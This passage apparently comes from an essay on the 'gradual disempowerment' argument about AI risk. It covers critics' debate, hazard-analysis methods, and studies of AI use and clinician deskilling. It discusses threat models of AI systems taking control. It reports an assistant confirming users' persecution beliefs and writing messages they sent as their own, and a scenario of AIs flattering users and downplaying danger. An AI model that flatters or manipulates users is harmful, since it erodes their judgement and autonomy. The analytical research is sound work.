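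Another critic accepted that society's alignment with human interests depends partly on human labour, but expected a small group of people to end up with most of the power. The critic named three conditions that would make complete disempowerment unlikely: AI systems don't lie egregiously or tamper with measurements, they don't get strong property rights before people are confident in them, and there is no world war. The critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if all three held, and what would stop a politician from winning votes by pointing out that people were starving. The critic wanted a simple, even caricatured, scenario in which each step was plausible and AI systems, rather than a few rich people, ended up in charge.

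One author answered most of these points individually. Large harms don't require lies, because a company can manipulate people with carefully chosen facts. AI systems may gain decision-making power through competition even if the law gives them no rights. A chief executive who notices that their company is doing damage can close the department responsible, but rivals will carry on. The critic found these answers helpful but still wanted what they called an existence proof, a single story showing all the pieces working together.

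Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest case against the paper. He argued that if people stop earning wages, capital owners will still have an income, aligned AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax AI's earnings. In his view, the economic argument therefore points to extreme inequality among humans, which he agreed was a serious risk, but doesn't show that all humans would lose control. He found it especially hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could lose power while they had truthful AI advisers, and he wrote that the paper wasn't concrete enough about how this would happen. He guessed that, with alignment solved, disempowerment of everyone was a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

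Davidson also argued that researchers could reasonably postpone work on a slow loss of influence, because people could study it as it happened, with better AI to help them. A sudden takeover by AI or by a small group, by contrast, might leave no time to respond once the danger was obvious.

This is the best general argument for giving slow harms less attention now, but it depends on people noticing the harm while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues expect the process that weakens human influence to also weaken people's ability to coordinate. One of them, replying to Davidson, thought this had already begun and gave the race between AI developers as an example. Davidson's attempt to improve their argument also makes waiting look riskier. In his scenario, people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger, and they treat warnings from the few who use more truthful systems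 as attacks. If this is at all likely, waiting is safe only if somebody starts measuring before the preference takes hold.

### Did the pressure for detail help?

The exchange improved the argument. Davidson began by doubting that gradual disempowerment was a distinct risk, then tried to write the strongest version of the argument himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, hundreds of firms adapting their products, and AI systems that don't seek power but divert most of what they produce to purposes of no value to people. In his scenario, competition makes these systems hard to refuse. He called the result "a coherent threat model" and found it more convincing than he had expected, but he still didn't rate it as a large risk.

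The replies defending the paper became more precise too. One raised the question of whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may approve decisions they no longer make, and if it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. A colleague replying on Kulveit's behalf explained why it matters that people would live on investments instead of wages. Someone who loses their savings but can still work doesn't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

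Detail also exposed a weak example, which a reader could not have challenged if the paper had said only that humanity may gradually lose power. The authors had compared humanity's future with that of the British monarchy, which kept its titles while losing its power. A reader pointed out that this was hardly gentle, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was deposed. The reader thought the history better suited a scenario in which AI seizes some countries by force and the rest give in.

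These critics wanted more detail about the pathway, specifically how particular people, such as shareholders and presidents, would lose what they have. None of them asked for a culprit or a date. Their request is hard to meet, because a claim about everyone has to explain the hardest cases.

There is some evidence that the requirement for concreteness also led people to set the argument for gradual disempowerment aside. Davidson had compared gradual disempowerment with takeover by AI or by a small group and found it less plausible. One of the paper's authors objected that this was a stricter test than asking whether the risk deserved consideration, and Davidson changed his wording. Kulveit has written that people often respond to the argument by turning it into a more familiar one about scheming machines or human power grabs. He also thought that AI companies had little to gain from engaging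 with it, and that fewer than ten economists were taking it seriously. He described these as personal impressions, and some people who treat the argument as a version of a familiar one may be right.

A comment from a technical alignment researcher is more revealing because it goes against the researcher's own interest. The researcher found the argument about gradual disempowerment important and couldn't refute it, but had no ideas for working on the problem and many for technical alignment. This created "an impulse to dismiss" the concern to justify continuing their current work, though the researcher still thought continuing was the right decision. If other researchers feel the same way, they can mistake a lack of research ideas for a reason to doubt a warning.

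Supplying things to do may therefore help more than supplying a culprit. Raymond Douglas (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, wrote that much of the interest in the paper had been about solutions, and he responded with a list of projects. Other researchers have tried to define the harm more exactly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a mathematical paper from August 2026, considers one person who relies on an AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures the harm as

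disempowerment = *V*(alone) − *V*(with the adviser)

Here *V*(alone) is the value the person could originally have secured with no adviser, and *V*(with the adviser) is the value they can now expect, given how they have come to behave. Both are measured against the person's original goals. If someone could have secured 10 units of what they wanted and can now expect only 7, the index is 3.

The definition is exact partly because it assumes that the person's goals stay fixed. The paper leaves to future work the case in which the adviser gradually changes those goals, which is close to the harm Li, Jiang and Liu described. A demand for precision can therefore lead researchers to take up a subject but focus on the part that is easiest to define.

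The argument still received attention, since a leading machine learning conference published it in 2025 and other researchers have built on it. Nobody has counted the people or money it attracted, so it is unknown whether a looser standard would have attracted more of either.

### Hazard analysis without a culprit

Safety engineers and medical researchers have methods they can start using without accusing anyone or predicting a date. The table shows what some of these methods require at the start.

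| Method | Actor | Event | Pathway | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's failure stories | No culprit, but a type of AI system | No | Yes | No |
| System-theoretic hazard analysis | No culprit, but a map of who controls what | A type of loss, with no date | Worked out during the analysis | No |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | No | A type of outcome, with no date | Worked out during the analysis | Rough bands |
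| Long-term study of users | No | No | A guess about what to look for | Yes |

Engineers traditionally looked for hazards by asking how each part of a machine could break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. This misses accidents in which every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find them. An analyst first decides which losses matter, then draws the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive information about the results. For every instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why the controller might do any of these things.

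The analysis can be applied to the hospitals, where the loss is patients harmed by advice that nobody could check. A health ministry controls hospital managers, managers control staffing, and the staff control whether the hospital follows the AI's advice. One dangerous omission is a manager not training a successor when a checker retires. A reasonable manager might make it because managers learn about bad advice from error reports, which checkers write. Fewer checkers write fewer reports, so the AI appears to be getting safer as the danger grows. Analysts can thus identify a serious flaw, and a remedy (testing the staff independently), without finding anyone at fault.

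Comparisons of STPA with older methods are encouraging but not decisive. In a 2012 MIT thesis, Vincent Balgos applied STPA to a blood gas analyser, a hospital machine that its maker had already analysed with FMEA. By Leveson's account, the maker's team had found 75 scenarios that could lead to an accident. Balgos found 175, including some that could produce a fault behind an earlier recall, which the first analysis had missed. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions. STPA found more software errors and a few more problems in how components interact, while FMEA found more component failures. Both methods found the same number of hazards at the level of the whole system.

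A larger count isn't necessarily better. An analyst can divide one hazard into three, and neither count shows how many of the hazards were too improbable to matter. If a method lists 175 scenarios, somebody still has to decide which deserve money. Leveson also has a stake in STPA, which she invented. Sulaman and colleagues' mixed result is probably a fairer guide, and it suggests using both methods, with STPA for failures that come from interactions.

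In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published argument that a company could safely use an AI system it didn't fully trust, and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss. The system he analyzed sits inside one company, so its controllers are easy to list.

### Putting probabilities on AI risks

Probabilistic risk assessment goes further and estimates how likely each failure is. Jackson and colleagues trace it to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a disaster into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The method assumes engineers can say in advance how the system might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this fits AI badly, because people use the same model for almost anything and its mistakes can be hard to see.

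The method adapted by Wisakanto and colleagues starts from a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace pathways forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms. They report risk in broad bands and record their assumptions. Working backwards should help with diffuse harms, since an assessor can begin with "hospitals can no longer detect wrong advice" and look for everything that might contribute to it.

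The arithmetic is easy to get wrong even for discrete harms. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If an AI model good enough for one step is always good enough for the others, the attack succeeds 50 percent of the time. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence, although this is rarely justified. Correcting the assumption quickly gets harder as the number of quantities grows, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45.

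### Following users over time

Finding out whether a slow change is happening at all takes studies of people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a tool that let them classify the conversations without reading users' messages. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the gradual disempowerment paper. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

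Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases in every 100 million conversations. In some cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users apparently sent before coming back for the next one. Some later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

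Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average one. This casts some doubt on the idea that people will object to a slow harm once it affects them. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might reflect changes in the models, in who gives feedback or in how much people trust AI, but the data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

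The study is large, but it can't show whether harm accumulates. Privacy rules limited the team to single conversations, so they could not follow one user from month to month. They argue that repeated episodes compound, because a person who acts on a distorted belief ends up in a situation shaped by it, but they did not measure this compounding.

Trials that follow the same people have been short. The four-week trial that Li, Jiang and Liu cite had 981 participants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly an AI system tried to form a relationship with them. Over four weeks, users came to enjoy the friendlier systems less, but grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of heavy use brought no detectable benefit to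 their mental or social health. Because the researchers assigned participants to these conditions, the results are good evidence of cause.

The result closest to the hospital example comes from Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within a few months. The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain some of the drop.

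This closely resembles the planted-error test. It measures what staff can do without AI, and it did not require a culprit or a disaster. It also shows that people sometimes assume a harm is too slow to measure without checking.

Smaller effects would take much larger studies to detect. If heavy use of an AI companion raised the yearly rate of depression from 5 to 6 percent, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of finding it. Among 100 million users, that one percentage point would be a million extra cases a year. A company may also replace its model several times before a five-year study ends, so the results would be about a product that no longer exists.

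### Boundaries and data

Jackson and colleagues' paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, shows how unevenly these methods have developed. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and parts of the loss of control over AI. It leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias, though it says some of its questions may apply to them. Even among the subjects it covers, only cybersecurity has an established public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation have no equivalent.

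Lack of data can't fully explain the choice. No AI-enabled catastrophe of the kind these models describe has happened, so nobody can check their predictions against real cases. Researchers instead rely on expert estimates, experiments on parts of the problem, and comparisons between several models. They could use the same methods to study the loss of skill in hospitals, where the Polish study already provides better data on the outcome than anyone has for an AI-assisted pandemic.

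A more serious obstacle is that diffuse harms lack clear boundaries, whereas an attack has a target and either succeeds or fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure analysis from October 2026, includes a pathway in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence. To meet its definition, people must have lost influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The analysis acknowledges that judging this means deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. More data wouldn't settle those questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds the same gap in the much narrower field of military AI. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, after which long-term studies might detect it before the worst effects.

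The diagrams can also exclude a diffuse harm. Many risk models use Bayesian networks, in which arrows run from causes to effects and can never form a loop. Jackson and colleagues note that such a network can't directly represent feedback. But gradual disempowerment consists largely of feedback, from the economy to politics to culture and back. A modeller can repeat the whole diagram for each year, but must then estimate many more quantities.

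One compromise is to study bounded pieces, such as one profession or one group of hospitals. This will often work, but it can miss the risk that the pieces fail together, as bank supervisors discovered. Kulveit describes conversations in which people who accept that AI will reduce workers' economic power say that the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop caring about citizens, they say that democratic culture will protect them, and when he questions that, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but if the economy, the state and culture all depend on people being useful, they could fail together. Separate studies might find that each was safe as long as the others held.

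Someone therefore has to study the connections before anyone can specify them well, and a funder that pays only for finished threat models will never fund that study. Workshop participants suggested that governments may need to help uncover risk scenarios, particularly for risks that are "diffuse and hard to observe directly". A small grant to map the pathway and propose a measurement would waste little money if the warning proved false, so under the formula for accepting warnings it should face a much lower bar than a grant for a full research programme.
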